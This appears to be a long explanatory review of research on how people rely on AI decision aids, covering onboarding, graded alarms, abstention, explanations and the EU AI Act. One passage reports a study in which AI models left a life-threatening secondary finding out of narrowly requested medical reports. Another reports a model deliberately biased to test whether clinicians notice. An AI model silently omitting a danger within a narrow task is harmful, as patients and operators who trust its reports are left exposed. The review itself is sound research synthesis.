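On the review and bird tasks, people who had both the AI and the descriptions did significantly better overall than people working alone. They did not do significantly better than people who had only the AI on any of the three tasks. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the AI and descriptions together than for the descriptions themselves, though with groups of 25 it could easily have missed a modest benefit from the descriptions. The descriptions also did not change how much people said they trusted the AI.

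Cabrera and colleagues advise developers to keep descriptions few, short and practical, because people start to ignore constant messages. Beggiato concluded that the more drivers are told about a system's limitations, the better in the long run. The two recommendations suit different moments, since Beggiato's drivers read one description before setting out, while Cabrera's participants saw a message each time a weak case appeared. Giving operators a full account beforehand and a few reminders at the point of decision would follow both recommendations, though neither study tested that combination.

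### A programme for onboarding

Employers who introduce an AI system usually show staff how to operate it. Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, argues that this introduction, or *onboarding*, should instead teach people when to rely on the system, and that employers should measure whether they have learned it. Lee divides the process into three stages:

- **Understand.** Users practise on a selected set of the AI's failures and on pairs of cases in which a small change reverses its answer.
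- **Control.** Users get cards stating when to trust the AI and when to double-check it, a list of situations in which they should not use it at all, and settings that they can safely change and restore.
- **Improve.** The organisation uses newly discovered failures to update the training, the settings and its own rules.

Lee would judge success by what people do rather than by how much they say they trust the AI. One proposed measure, the *reliance slope*, is the share of the AI's correct answers that a person accepts minus the share of its wrong answers they accept. A perfect operator scores 1, and one who accepts everything scores 0. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 18 of the 42 people with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis. If all 42 had accepted every correct diagnosis, their slope as a group would have been about 0.57.

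Researchers also measure what people do after they see the AI fail. People may reject that one answer and carry on as before, or change how they treat later cases. The worker in the assembly-line game did something in between when she learned about small red circles but not small blue ones.

Lee proposes a framework and measures but does not test them on users, and calls the measures a starting point that needs validation in each field. Bahner and colleagues' experiment supports the idea of practising on selected failures, but Lee reports no result showing that the three stages together make decisions safer.

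The reliance slope would also be hard to use for a machine that seldom fails. If an AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a month's records may contain one or two errors. That is far too few to estimate how often an operator accepts them, so employers would have to stage failures.

After a study with about 450 participants, engineers at Ohio State University also recommend staged failures. The university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports their conclusion that good AI performance and brief training are not enough in hospitals or aircraft. They want organisations to test the people and the algorithm together, with the AI performing well, moderately and badly, before relying on either.

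### Do people neglect the failures that nobody taught them?

A list of known failures could do harm if operators assumed it was complete. An operator who has learned to watch for two weaknesses may watch less carefully for others, including any that nobody has found yet.

Bahner and colleagues' experiment is the most direct evidence against this worry. Students who had trained on missing alarms, but not on wrong diagnoses, followed the wrong diagnosis about as often as students without that training. However, with 23 students, the experiment could not have detected a moderate increase in neglect. Many students in both groups followed the wrong diagnosis, which also left limited room for training to raise that number.

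Cabrera and colleagues report that people who read descriptions of an AI's weak spots relied on it more in cases the descriptions did not cover. On ordinary hotel reviews, which had no description, people's accuracy was an estimated 13.5 percentage points higher with the AI than without it, and 20.5 points higher with both the AI and the descriptions. The difference between the two groups with the AI was not statistically significant, so the extra reliance may be due to chance.

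If the effect is real, it helped in this study because the AI was right in 95% of the cases without a description. It would have done harm if those cases had included another type that the AI often got wrong. The students in Dzindolet and colleagues' study likewise relied too much on a detector once they knew why it made mistakes.

Teaching operators an incomplete list of a machine's weak spots can still be worthwhile. Suppose operators accept half of the wrong answers in each of two weak spots, and each one they accept does 4 units of harm. Teaching them about the first weak spot stops them from accepting any wrong answers there, which prevents 2 units of harm per wrong answer. If they then relax and accept 70% of the wrong answers in the second, that adds 0.8 units of harm per wrong answer there. The training does more good than harm unless wrong answers are more than two and a half times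 as common in the second weak spot, or accepting one does much more harm there.

That last condition can easily hold in aviation, since the rarest failure may be the one that destroys the aircraft. Telling operators that the list is incomplete may not be enough, because 74% of the students in Bahner's experiment followed the wrong diagnosis despite having heard a general warning of that kind. Training time might be better spent staging at least one failure of every function, including some that trainees have not read about, so that they practise discovering failures as well as recognising them.

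### The duty to disclose limitations in the EU

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires providers of AI systems that it classes as high-risk to tell operators about failures. These systems include some used in managing power, gas and water supplies. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that state how accurate the system is and list known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy or make its use a danger to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

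Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, their own tendency to rely too much on the machine.

Article 13 requires more than a single accuracy figure. But a provider can disclose only what it knows or could foresee, so the duty does not cover the unforeseen failures that worry trainers most. The duty also concerns only what the instructions contain, and Beggiato's drivers forgot limitations they had read about in the manual but did not encounter. Article 14's aim of making overseers aware of automation bias is also modest, given how little a warning achieved in Bahner's experiment. Providers who took Article 14 seriously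 would have to test whether overseers catch the system's errors.

The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including these duties, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as those in energy and water supply, and the later one to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

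Even then, both articles will mostly not apply to cars and aircraft, because the Act leaves them to separate EU laws on vehicle and aviation safety. The Act requires the European Commission to take requirements like these into account when it makes new rules under those laws, so what pilots and drivers learn about their machines will depend on how the Commission does that.

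## Decision support that simplifies, grades or withholds advice

Training and instructions are meant to give operators a more accurate understanding of how the machine behaves. Designers can also change the advice itself, so that an operator with imperfect knowledge makes fewer harmful mistakes. *Approximate decision support* has no settled definition, but it loosely describes aids that give simplified, graded or incomplete recommendations. Researchers usually use narrower terms, such as "learning to defer" or "continuous support".

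An exact recommendation may not be the best way to support an operator. Operators confuse similar situations. They often have information that nobody entered into the machine, as when a doctor knows which diseases run in a patient's family. They also see the same confident display whether the advice is right or wrong.

### Instructions that people can carry out

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. *Computing Policies That Account For The Effects Of Human Agent Uncertainty* (Gopalakrishnan, Verma and Kambhampati, 2022) calculates policies for people who may misidentify the state they are in. The model's inputs are how often a person mistakes one state for another, how often they hesitate between several, and how often they look again when they hesitate. Someone who can't tell two states apart needs to look again only if the policy assigns them different actions.

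In a hypothetical plant, small and large leaks are equally common, and an operator mistakes each for the other 20% of the time. The exact policy is to patch small leaks and shut the plant down for large ones. The right action scores 10 in either case, shutting down for a small leak scores 7, and patching a large leak scores −20.

| Policy | Small leak | Large leak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, with no mistakes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
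| Exact, with 20% of leaks misidentified | 9.4 | 4 | 6.7 |
| Exact, with a second look that costs 1 and halves the mistakes | 8.7 | 6 | 7.35 |
| Shut down for every leak | 7 | 10 | 8.5 |

The simpler policy works best for this operator, although it is more drastic than necessary for half of the leaks. If the operator misidentified fewer than about 9% of leaks, the exact policy would be better even without a second look. A designer therefore has to measure how often people confuse the states before simplifying the instructions.

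Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested the idea by having people move through a small grid on a computer screen. A colour shown for half a second indicated the current position, and a policy listed which arrow key to press for each colour. The grid included two similar greens and two similar reds. In a preliminary test, the researchers measured how often 16 people confused the colours. Another 19 people then used two policies, one optimal for someone who never mistook a colour and one that allowed for the measured confusion.

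The second policy saved an average of 1.45 points per run, in a game where reaching the goal earned 10. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0147), but this p-value is consistent with a test that treats each person's three runs as independent, which probably overstates the certainty. The result supports the principle on a very simple task.

Under a simplified policy, an operator who shuts down for every leak gets no practice in telling leaks apart, and will be poorly prepared if a shutdown is ever impossible. The calculation also requires a complete list of states, so it offers no protection against a failure state the designers did not foresee.

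### Alarms graded by likelihood

A graded alarm shows how likely it is to be real, which can reduce the harm from frequent false alarms. In 100,000 checks, the 99% accurate detector described earlier would catch 99 of 100 faults and give 999 false alarms. If it could distinguish strong readings from weak ones, designers could divide its alarms into two grades.

| Alarm | Real faults | False alarms | Share that are real |
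|---|---|---|---|
| Single grade | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| "Likely" | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| "Possible" | 19 | 979 | 2% |

Suppose a needless response counts as 1 unit of loss and a missed fault as 20. With a single grade of alarm, the operator does best to respond to every alarm. The total loss is 1,019, from 999 needless responses and the one fault that set off no alarm. With two grades, the operator can respond only to "likely" alarms, which reduces the total loss to 420, from 20 needless responses and 20 missed faults.

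If a missed fault costs 1,000, however, the operator should respond to both grades, and the grading only helps to decide which alarm to deal with first. Grading by likelihood therefore saves the most work where missing some faults is acceptable, and in safety-critical work it often isn't. Grading can also create a knowledge gap. Operators who get used to ignoring "possible" alarms will miss 19 faults, and if those are mostly slow leaks, they may come to believe that slow leaks are rare.

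Carlin, Schurr and Marecki (2012), in *ALARMS*, designed a graded alerting system for future cockpits, where they expected new sensors to produce more alerts than a pilot could handle. It combines the alerts from separate aircraft systems to estimate the underlying hazard. For example, an altitude deviation becomes more certain if two systems report it. The grades mainly show how soon someone must act. A directive requires action within 10 seconds, a warning within 10 to 15 and a caution within 40, while an advisory is not critical. A pilot also needs to know how likely the hazard is, because an improbable hazard may still demand an immediate response.

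The system also plans how much work to leave to the pilot. In one example with bad weather and an altitude deviation, the pilot handles both hazards when there is time, but the automation takes over the less important one as the deadline approaches. The system can leave a hazard alone without telling the pilot. That reduces the pilot's workload, but if the system has underestimated the hazard, the pilot has no reason to suspect the error. The plans depend on assumptions about how efficiently pilots work in each phase of flight, which pilots would have to confirm in tests.

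### Stated confidence and abstention

An aid can display a confidence level with each answer. The machine discussed earlier is right in 90% of cases, and its operator gains 1 for accepting a right answer, loses 4 for accepting a wrong one, and gets 0 for overruling the machine. Suppose it displays 95% confidence in 80 of every 100 cases and 70% in the other 20, and both figures are accurate. An operator who accepts only the 95% answers averages 0.6 per decision, compared with 0.5 for accepting every answer. An operator who knew exactly which answers were wrong would average 0.9, so the confidence figures provide a quarter of the possible improvement.

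*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier experiments and reports that stated confidence has repeatedly helped people decide when to rely on an AI, while explanations have had mixed results. But the confidence figures have to be accurate, and a model can be wrong even when its stated confidence is high. If the machine in the example stated 85% for the 20 harder cases, the operator would accept every answer and gain nothing from the display.

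An aid that *abstains* gives no answer when its confidence is too low, or warns that a case is beyond its competence. Withholding the 20 less certain answers would also earn the operator 0.6, without the operator having to interpret a percentage. But the designer would then choose the threshold, and an operator who cannot do the job by hand, or for whom a mistake would do less harm than the designer assumed, might prefer uncertain advice to none. Abstention does not prevent mistakes the aid makes with high confidence. It also leaves the operator with the hard cases, often without recent practice on easy ones, as Bainbridge warned.

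An aid can also give a range instead of an exact answer. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, propose this for chemical plants. One model calculates an exact setting for a control, and a second, which experts can inspect more easily, calculates a range. If the exact setting falls outside the range, the operator sees only the range and the procedure, because an exact figure would suggest too much certainty when the models disagree.

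Zhang and colleagues describe an aid, built by Lindvall and colleagues, that directs pathologists to areas of an image that might contain a tumour but withholds the model's classification of those areas. The designers set it to include doubtful areas, so a pathologist who finds no tumour in the areas shown can be fairly sure that the rest of the image is clear. This holds only for the kinds of tumour that the model can detect, and a pathologist would need to know which those are.

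### Why finding good advice may take trial and error

Designers may be unable to work out in advance what an aid should tell the operator. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) analyse this problem mathematically in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*. In a *bandit* problem, someone chooses repeatedly between options and sees only the result of the option chosen.

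In each round of the model, the machine receives some information, such as a patient's genome, and sends the doctor a recommendation. The doctor combines it with private information, such as the patient's family history, and chooses a treatment. Both then observe how well the treatment worked. The machine has a set of rules for giving advice, and the doctor has a set of rules for using it. The aim is to find the pair of rules that works best together. *Regret* is the total shortfall in results compared with using that pair from the start.

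If the machine and the doctor shared all their information and had access to each other's rules, each result would be evidence about many advice rules at once. A success with treatment A would count in favour of every rule that would have led the doctor to choose A. But if the doctor has private information, or uses advice in a way the machine cannot predict, no one can tell what the doctor would have done with different advice. In the worst case, the result is then evidence only about the advice rule actually used.

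Let T be the number of decisions, K the number of possible actions, and N₁ and N₂ the numbers of rules available to the machine and the human. If the machine and the human share everything, they can keep their regret to at most √(2TK ln(N₁N₂)). If information is private, or if the rules are opaque, meaning that neither side knows the other's, regret is at least c√(TN₁) on some problems, where c is a constant, even with only two actions and a human who always follows the same rule.

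The difference matters when there are many ways to give advice. Suppose the human's rule is fixed and the designers consider 1,000 advice rules instead of 10. To guarantee the same average shortfall per decision, they would need about three times as many decisions if everything is shared, but 100 times as many in the worst case if some information is private.

Simpler advice can make the problem easier. If the machine has only a few possible messages and the human always responds to each in the same way, the regret again grows with the logarithm of the number of advice rules. An aid that either names one of K actions or defers to the human meets the first condition, because it has only K + 1 messages. This is a mathematical argument for simple advice and abstention, but it assumes fixed responses, and operators change how they respond as they learn about a machine. Bordt and von Luxburg conjecture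 that even yes-or-no advice is hard to optimise while the human is still learning when to override it.

They also prove that the human and the machine can come close to the best possible worst-case result if the human chooses which of the machine's advice rules to try. Designers can do something similar by building a few versions of an aid and testing them with its intended users. These tests should be controlled studies, because trial and error on real patients or aircraft is dangerous. However, the model is optimistic because it assumes that both sides reason perfectly and see the result of every decision.

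### Support for pilots' own reasoning

Zhang and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind with 32 professional pilots. In a flight simulator, each pilot had to choose where to land when an emergency prevented the aircraft from continuing as planned. Eight pilots used each of four versions of an aid on a tablet:

- The baseline version listed the weather, runways and other facts for nearby airports.
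- The recommendation version also suggested up to three airports once the emergency began.
- The continuous version highlighted possible problems at airports throughout the flight but never recommended one.
- The combined version gave continuous hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The continuous version is a form of *forward support*, which helps people reason from the situation to a decision. When people are given a recommendation, they tend to start from it and look for reasons to accept or reject it.

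In the most revealing scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport. The aid ranked Hanover first because it did not account for air traffic. In the real event behind the scenario, so many flights had diverted to Hanover that the airport filled up. The researchers had told the pilots that the aid covered only the factors in its table. They counted any pilot who chose Hanover without considering traffic as over-reliant.

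| Version | Over-reliant pilots |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Only the recommendation version was significantly worse than the baseline. A direct comparison of six pilots with four, with the same statistical test, gives a p-value of about 0.30, so the result does not establish that continuous hints are safer than recommendations. The evidence that recommendations narrowed pilots' thinking is somewhat stronger, because the only two pilots in the recommendation group who considered traffic had ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options.

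The hints also influenced pilots more than the researchers intended. The aid marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, which was a good alternative to Hanover. Pilots considered the wet runways harmless but found the colour hard to ignore, and one said the red marking had made Hanover look more attractive. Highlighting information can therefore act as a recommendation even when the designer means to withhold one.

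Forward support had a clearer effect on speed. After an engine failure, pilots with the combined version decided about two minutes faster than those with the baseline. When a passenger had a suspected heart attack over the sea, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but this difference was not significant at the 5% level. Many pilots who saw the hints in normal flight had already picked Casablanca for urgent problems, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Those who saw only the recommendation had to check it from scratch. Preparation helped less when pilots spent several minutes dealing with the engine and the aircraft had moved on, or when the emergency was not the urgent kind they had planned for.

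Thirty of the 32 pilots said the main benefit was having so much information in one place. The baseline version provided that too, and it had the fewest over-reliant pilots. A well-organised table may therefore be the safest aid for some decisions, though it was slower after the engine failure.

### Faster responses in a simulated control room

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested several kinds of support in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and the analysis included 87 of them. They were split into four equal groups. The first had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms sorted by priority, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth also had AI advice. Everyone faced two faults in a tank's pressure system and then a cooling fault that threatened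 to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms.

Prioritising the alarms made little difference for the two pressure faults. During the alarm flood, participants with prioritised alarms were less likely to let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm (p = 0.034). One would expect sorting to help during a flood, but the researchers made about 30 comparisons between these two groups, so one or two would probably appear significant by chance.

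The AI aid detected a fault early, described its likely consequences and simplified the standard procedure to the steps that the situation required. For both pressure faults, participants with this advice reacted and recovered faster than the third group and had fewer alarms. They also scored better on overall performance, but the researchers graded this by recovery time, so it is not a separate benefit. In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that participants with advice acknowledged more alarms. Error rates did not differ significantly for any of the three faults.

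Abbas and colleagues reported a year earlier on 47 participants in the same simulator, some with AI advice and some without. The set-up and group sizes suggest that these were the third and fourth groups of the larger experiment, so the two papers are probably not independent evidence. Abbas and colleagues also found that participants with the aid responded faster and reported a lower workload, but the final outcomes for the plant were nearly the same. Abbas and colleagues rated overall performance higher without the aid, which conflicts with the later paper. They averaged the three scenarios, while Amazu and colleagues kept them separate, which may explain part of the conflict.

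Participants with the aid also had lower *situation awareness*, their grasp of what the plant was doing and what would happen next. According to the paper's abstract, the aid increased it, but the comparison between the groups shows the reverse. Eye-tracking showed that participants with the aid looked more at its suggestions and less at the full procedures, which may explain their lower awareness. Poor awareness does little harm while the advice is right, but it could do much more if the advice were wrong. Abbas and colleagues did not test this, since they treated the suggestions as ideal and used scenarios with faults in the plant rather than in the advice.

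### When a narrow task hides a danger

A shorter or more focused answer can leave out something the operator needs to know. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave AI models 64 written descriptions of medical images. Each included a lung nodule and an unrelated, potentially life-threatening finding, such as air trapped around a lung. When Shin asked for all clinically significant findings, four models mentioned the unrelated finding almost every time. They mentioned it much less often when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.

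| Model | Mentioned the second danger in a nodule work-up |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

None of the models mentioned the danger when told to report only the nodule. They may just have been following that instruction, but a doctor who asks for a detailed work-up of a nodule is not asking the model to leave out an emergency. The two GPT models completed the requested work-up about nine times in ten, so they would have scored well on a test of that task alone.

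Short answers had the most omissions. In a follow-up test, a single question about the nodule produced answers averaging 189 characters, compared with 1,770 for an open request, and the short answers almost never mentioned the second danger. When Shin asked more questions, the answers grew longer and the Claude models began to mention the danger again, but the GPT models still left it out. A designer who shortens advice to help a busy operator could remove a warning without realising it.

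The problem can be avoided. Among three more capable models tested on 24 cases, GPT-5 never mentioned the second danger in its usable nodule reports and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely did, but Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it at least 83% of the time. Shin also had a second model check each narrow report from GPT-4o mini against the original description for omissions, and it found the missing danger in all 24 cases.

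This check also raised three false alerts in 24 cases that contained no second danger. If only 1% of scans contained a second danger, this rate would produce about 12 false alerts for every real one. The check could still be worthwhile, since a missed emergency may be fatal, but it would bring back the problem of alarms that staff learn to ignore.

Shin built the cases from templates, used AI models to judge the answers and involved no doctors. The study therefore shows how an aid can omit a danger, but not how often an operator would miss it as a result. A doctor who also reads the whole scan may find the second danger, but one who takes a thorough nodule report to mean that the rest of the scan is clear has a new knowledge gap.

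### Design requirements and how far they have been tested

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) condenses a review of 120 articles into 14 rules of thumb for designers. It recommends numbers, icons and pop-up alerts for simple, predictable settings, and graphs and permanently visible information for complex, uncertain ones. The control-room results fit this advice, since the shortened procedures helped with the pressure faults and did little in the alarm flood. Other rules are to make technology no more assertive than necessary and to show data in context. For example, a marathon runner's low resting heart rate may keep setting off a hospital alarm, but staff who can see the patient's normal rate will know that the alarm limit is wrong.

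Eight practitioners used an early version of the rules to evaluate five designs. Another 13 then each used a revised version to rate two technologies, and the researchers revised the rules again based on their comments. These trials tested whether designers could understand and apply the rules.

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor et al., 2026) sorts 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research into six broad categories, one of which covers decision support. The example for that category is an aid that suggests actions, explains its reasoning and notifies the human when it has too little data to recommend anything, so abstention is part of the specification. After five specialists assessed the categories, the researchers could classify 412 of another 448 requirements. This is good evidence that the taxonomy covers what engineers already ask for,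 but it will not include requirements that nobody has written.

Neither set of trials measured whether operators make better decisions with an aid that meets the requirements. To find out, researchers would have to test operators with such an aid, including in cases where its advice is wrong, incomplete or missing.

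## Whether explanations reveal when a machine is wrong

Researchers have run many such tests on aids that give reasons for their advice. An *explanation* is information about why a machine produced an output, such as a list of the measurements that counted most, a sentence of argument, or a coloured map of the parts of an X-ray that influenced a diagnosis. Designers hope that operators will reject advice when they see a bad reason for it. Operators could then catch individual mistakes, perhaps even ones that nobody had foreseen, without first learning the machine's error boundary.

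### What people can learn from an explanation

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, separate three things a person might learn: how the machine decides, what the right answer is, and where the machine's answer differs from the right one (the error boundary). They examined 32 studies that measured people's understanding of models that came with explanations, and every measure concerned one of these three.

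The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that researchers deliberately trained to report a high chance of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The map explaining its answer for one patient's chest X-ray coloured the collar bones, chest bones and spine, because low bone density is a sign of age. Anyone can see from this map that the answer depends on the bones. A doctor who knows that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs can also conclude that the answer has no good basis, and can then examine the lungs to find the right one. A person without that knowledge has no reason to object, and may come to believe that pneumonia shows in the bones.

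Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They assume that a program computes the explanation from the model alone, and that the model has already given the best answer it can. Once a person has seen that answer, the explanation contains no further evidence about whether the answer is correct. The person can detect a mistake only by using their own knowledge of the task. A person who has none does best to follow the machine, and the two together cannot outperform the machine alone.

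The proof does not cover explanations that include outside evidence. If developers have checked a model's confidence figures against cases with known answers, even someone who doesn't know the task can use the figures to identify risky cases and choose a safe fallback. Chen and colleagues recommend adding such evidence to explanations. An explanation from a model that detects fake hotel reviews could include how often the model has been right when its verdict depended mainly on the word "Chicago".

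People can also learn about the task itself from a surprising explanation, if they work out the reason for it. In one collection of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a sign of a fake because paid writers had invented stays at Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay seldom mention particular streets or neighbourhoods.

In an experiment with 242 people, Chen and colleagues tested how task knowledge affects agreement with a model. Participants guessed from a person's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw a model's prediction and which of the two features it had relied on. For 106 participants, the researchers relabelled the features "A" and "B" so that ordinary knowledge couldn't help them. These participants agreed with 71% of the predictions, and those who saw the real labels agreed with 54%. The researchers made half the predictions contradict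 what most people would expect, so the lower figure largely reflects people rejecting answers they found implausible.

The model's reasons affected participants' agreement much less than its answers did. The seventy participants believed that income rises with both age and education, and that education matters more. When the model made the prediction they expected, they agreed with it 91% of the time if it had relied on education and 84% if it had relied on age. When the prediction was unexpected, they agreed at most 25% of the time. A bad reason for a plausible answer therefore deterred few participants, which is worrying because operators most need help catching wrong answers that seem plausible.

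### Doctors who knew enough to object

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians would notice models like the one that relied on age. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without a model's rating, they were right about 73% of the time. When a case included a rating, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw a coloured map.

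| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy compared with working alone |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no map | +2.9 percentage points |
| Ordinary model with map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no map | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with map | about −9 points |

Out of 100 diagnoses, the biased model would reduce the number correct from about 73 to 62, and the maps would raise it only to 64. Healthcare Dive reports that this improvement was not statistically significant.

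These clinicians surely knew that pneumonia affects the lungs, so task knowledge is not enough for spotting a mistake, though it may be necessary, as Chen and colleagues argue. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A coloured patch over the spine could mean that the model relied on bone density, but a clinician could take it for a harmless flaw in the image. A map can also give false reassurance when the colour lies over the lungs, because the model may have used the right part of the image and still misinterpreted it.

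The clinicians had only written cases, and examining the patients might have given them other reasons to doubt the model. On the other hand, the researchers had built in an unusually crude bias, and a subtler one would be harder to see. The result is a particular problem for regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, but this safeguard works only if clinicians catch the model's mistakes.

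### When an explanation only persuades

Many earlier studies reported that people made better decisions with explained advice than without help. Bansal, Wu and colleagues re-examined eight of these studies in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) and found that in every one the machine alone would have done better than people using its advice. In one study of fake reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the machine, but the machine alone was right 87% of the time. When the machine is that much better, anything that makes people accept its advice more often will raise their scores, even if they understand none of it.

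To distinguish understanding from persuasion, Bansal and colleagues used machines about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who had to pass a short screening test. The workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam. Some saw the machine's answer and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text in the review or a short written argument for an answer to the logic question.

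In the beer review task, people alone were right 82% of the time and the machine 84%. People who saw the machine's answer and confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Those who also saw the most influential words highlighted reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks, even when a human expert had written them. For beer reviews and logic questions, people with explanations did better when the machine was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

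Book reviews were an exception, where people who saw highlighted words were about five percentage points more accurate when the machine was wrong than those who saw only its confidence. Most of the machine's mistakes there were on reviews that people easily got right alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw these obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the machine less. This fits Chen and colleagues' argument, since the participants had the knowledge to object.

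Bansal and colleagues also tried to make explanations less one-sided by highlighting the evidence for both possible answers when the machine's confidence was below a threshold. People agreed with the machine less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve. The machine was right about 18 of the 25 low-confidence beer reviews. To benefit from being suspicious, readers had to know which seven answers were wrong, because overruling all 25 would cause more errors than accepting them.

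Medical studies report similarly small gains. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right about 82.5% of the scans without help, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% after they also saw a map of the areas that influenced it. The last increase equals one more correct scan for every five surgeons, and it was not statistically significant. The surgeons saw the three versions in that order, so the increase might come from another look at the scan.

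When a study reports more favourable results, it matters which cases the researchers included. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations helped, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct. An explanation that simply made people more compliant would also have improved accuracy in those cases.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

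*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations have often failed to stop people from accepting wrong answers because checking an answer takes effort and accepting it takes none. If reading the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, many people will do neither and simply accept the answer. On this view, an explanation helps only if it makes wrong answers much easier to check.

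The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. Tracing a highlighted line through a maze that size is far quicker than solving it. The same route written as a list ("left, up, right, up") worked no better than no explanation.

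Participants also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If the AI is wrong about one maze in four, checking every suggestion and correcting the mistakes earns an extra 12.5 cents per maze at the higher rate but only a quarter of a cent at the lower one, so skipping the check at the lower rate is hardly careless.

In the most striking version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw it accepted a wrong exit. But a program that can colour the route this way has already detected that the answer is wrong, so it could withhold the answer instead of relying on a person to notice the colour.

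The maze studies show that explanations can reveal when a machine is wrong, but under conditions that few real aids meet. Anyone can fully check a route through a maze by following it. A map over an X-ray gives only a clue to what influenced the model, so the doctor still has to read the X-ray. An aid that recommends a landing airport and lists the runway length and fuel required may come closer to the maze, since the crew can compare both with their charts. However, the crew can check only the factors listed, and the aid used by the pilots who accepted Hanover in Zhang and colleagues' simulator left out air traffic.

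*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. It also reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

### What the combined experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The paper reports each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

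| Comparison | Average difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. Explaining the AI's output made no significant difference to either comparison.

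Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with the hotel reviews and bird pictures from Cabrera and colleagues' study. The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks. People working alone judged 55% of the reviews correctly, and with the AI they reached 69%, still below the AI alone. With the bird pictures, they went from 81% alone to 90% with the AI, better than either achieved separately. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine.

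Both tasks left room for improvement. If people and the AI had made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. People came fairly close to that limit with the birds but fell far short with the reviews. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) gives the same two reasons why a person and an AI together may not do better than either alone. Their mistakes may overlap too much, or the person may rely on the AI in the wrong cases. Explanations could help only with the second problem.

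Steyvers and Kumar also describe how people can judge an AI without being told how accurate it is, by checking whether it agrees with them in cases where they are sure of the answer. A doctor can do this with familiar diseases, but a novice has few such cases.

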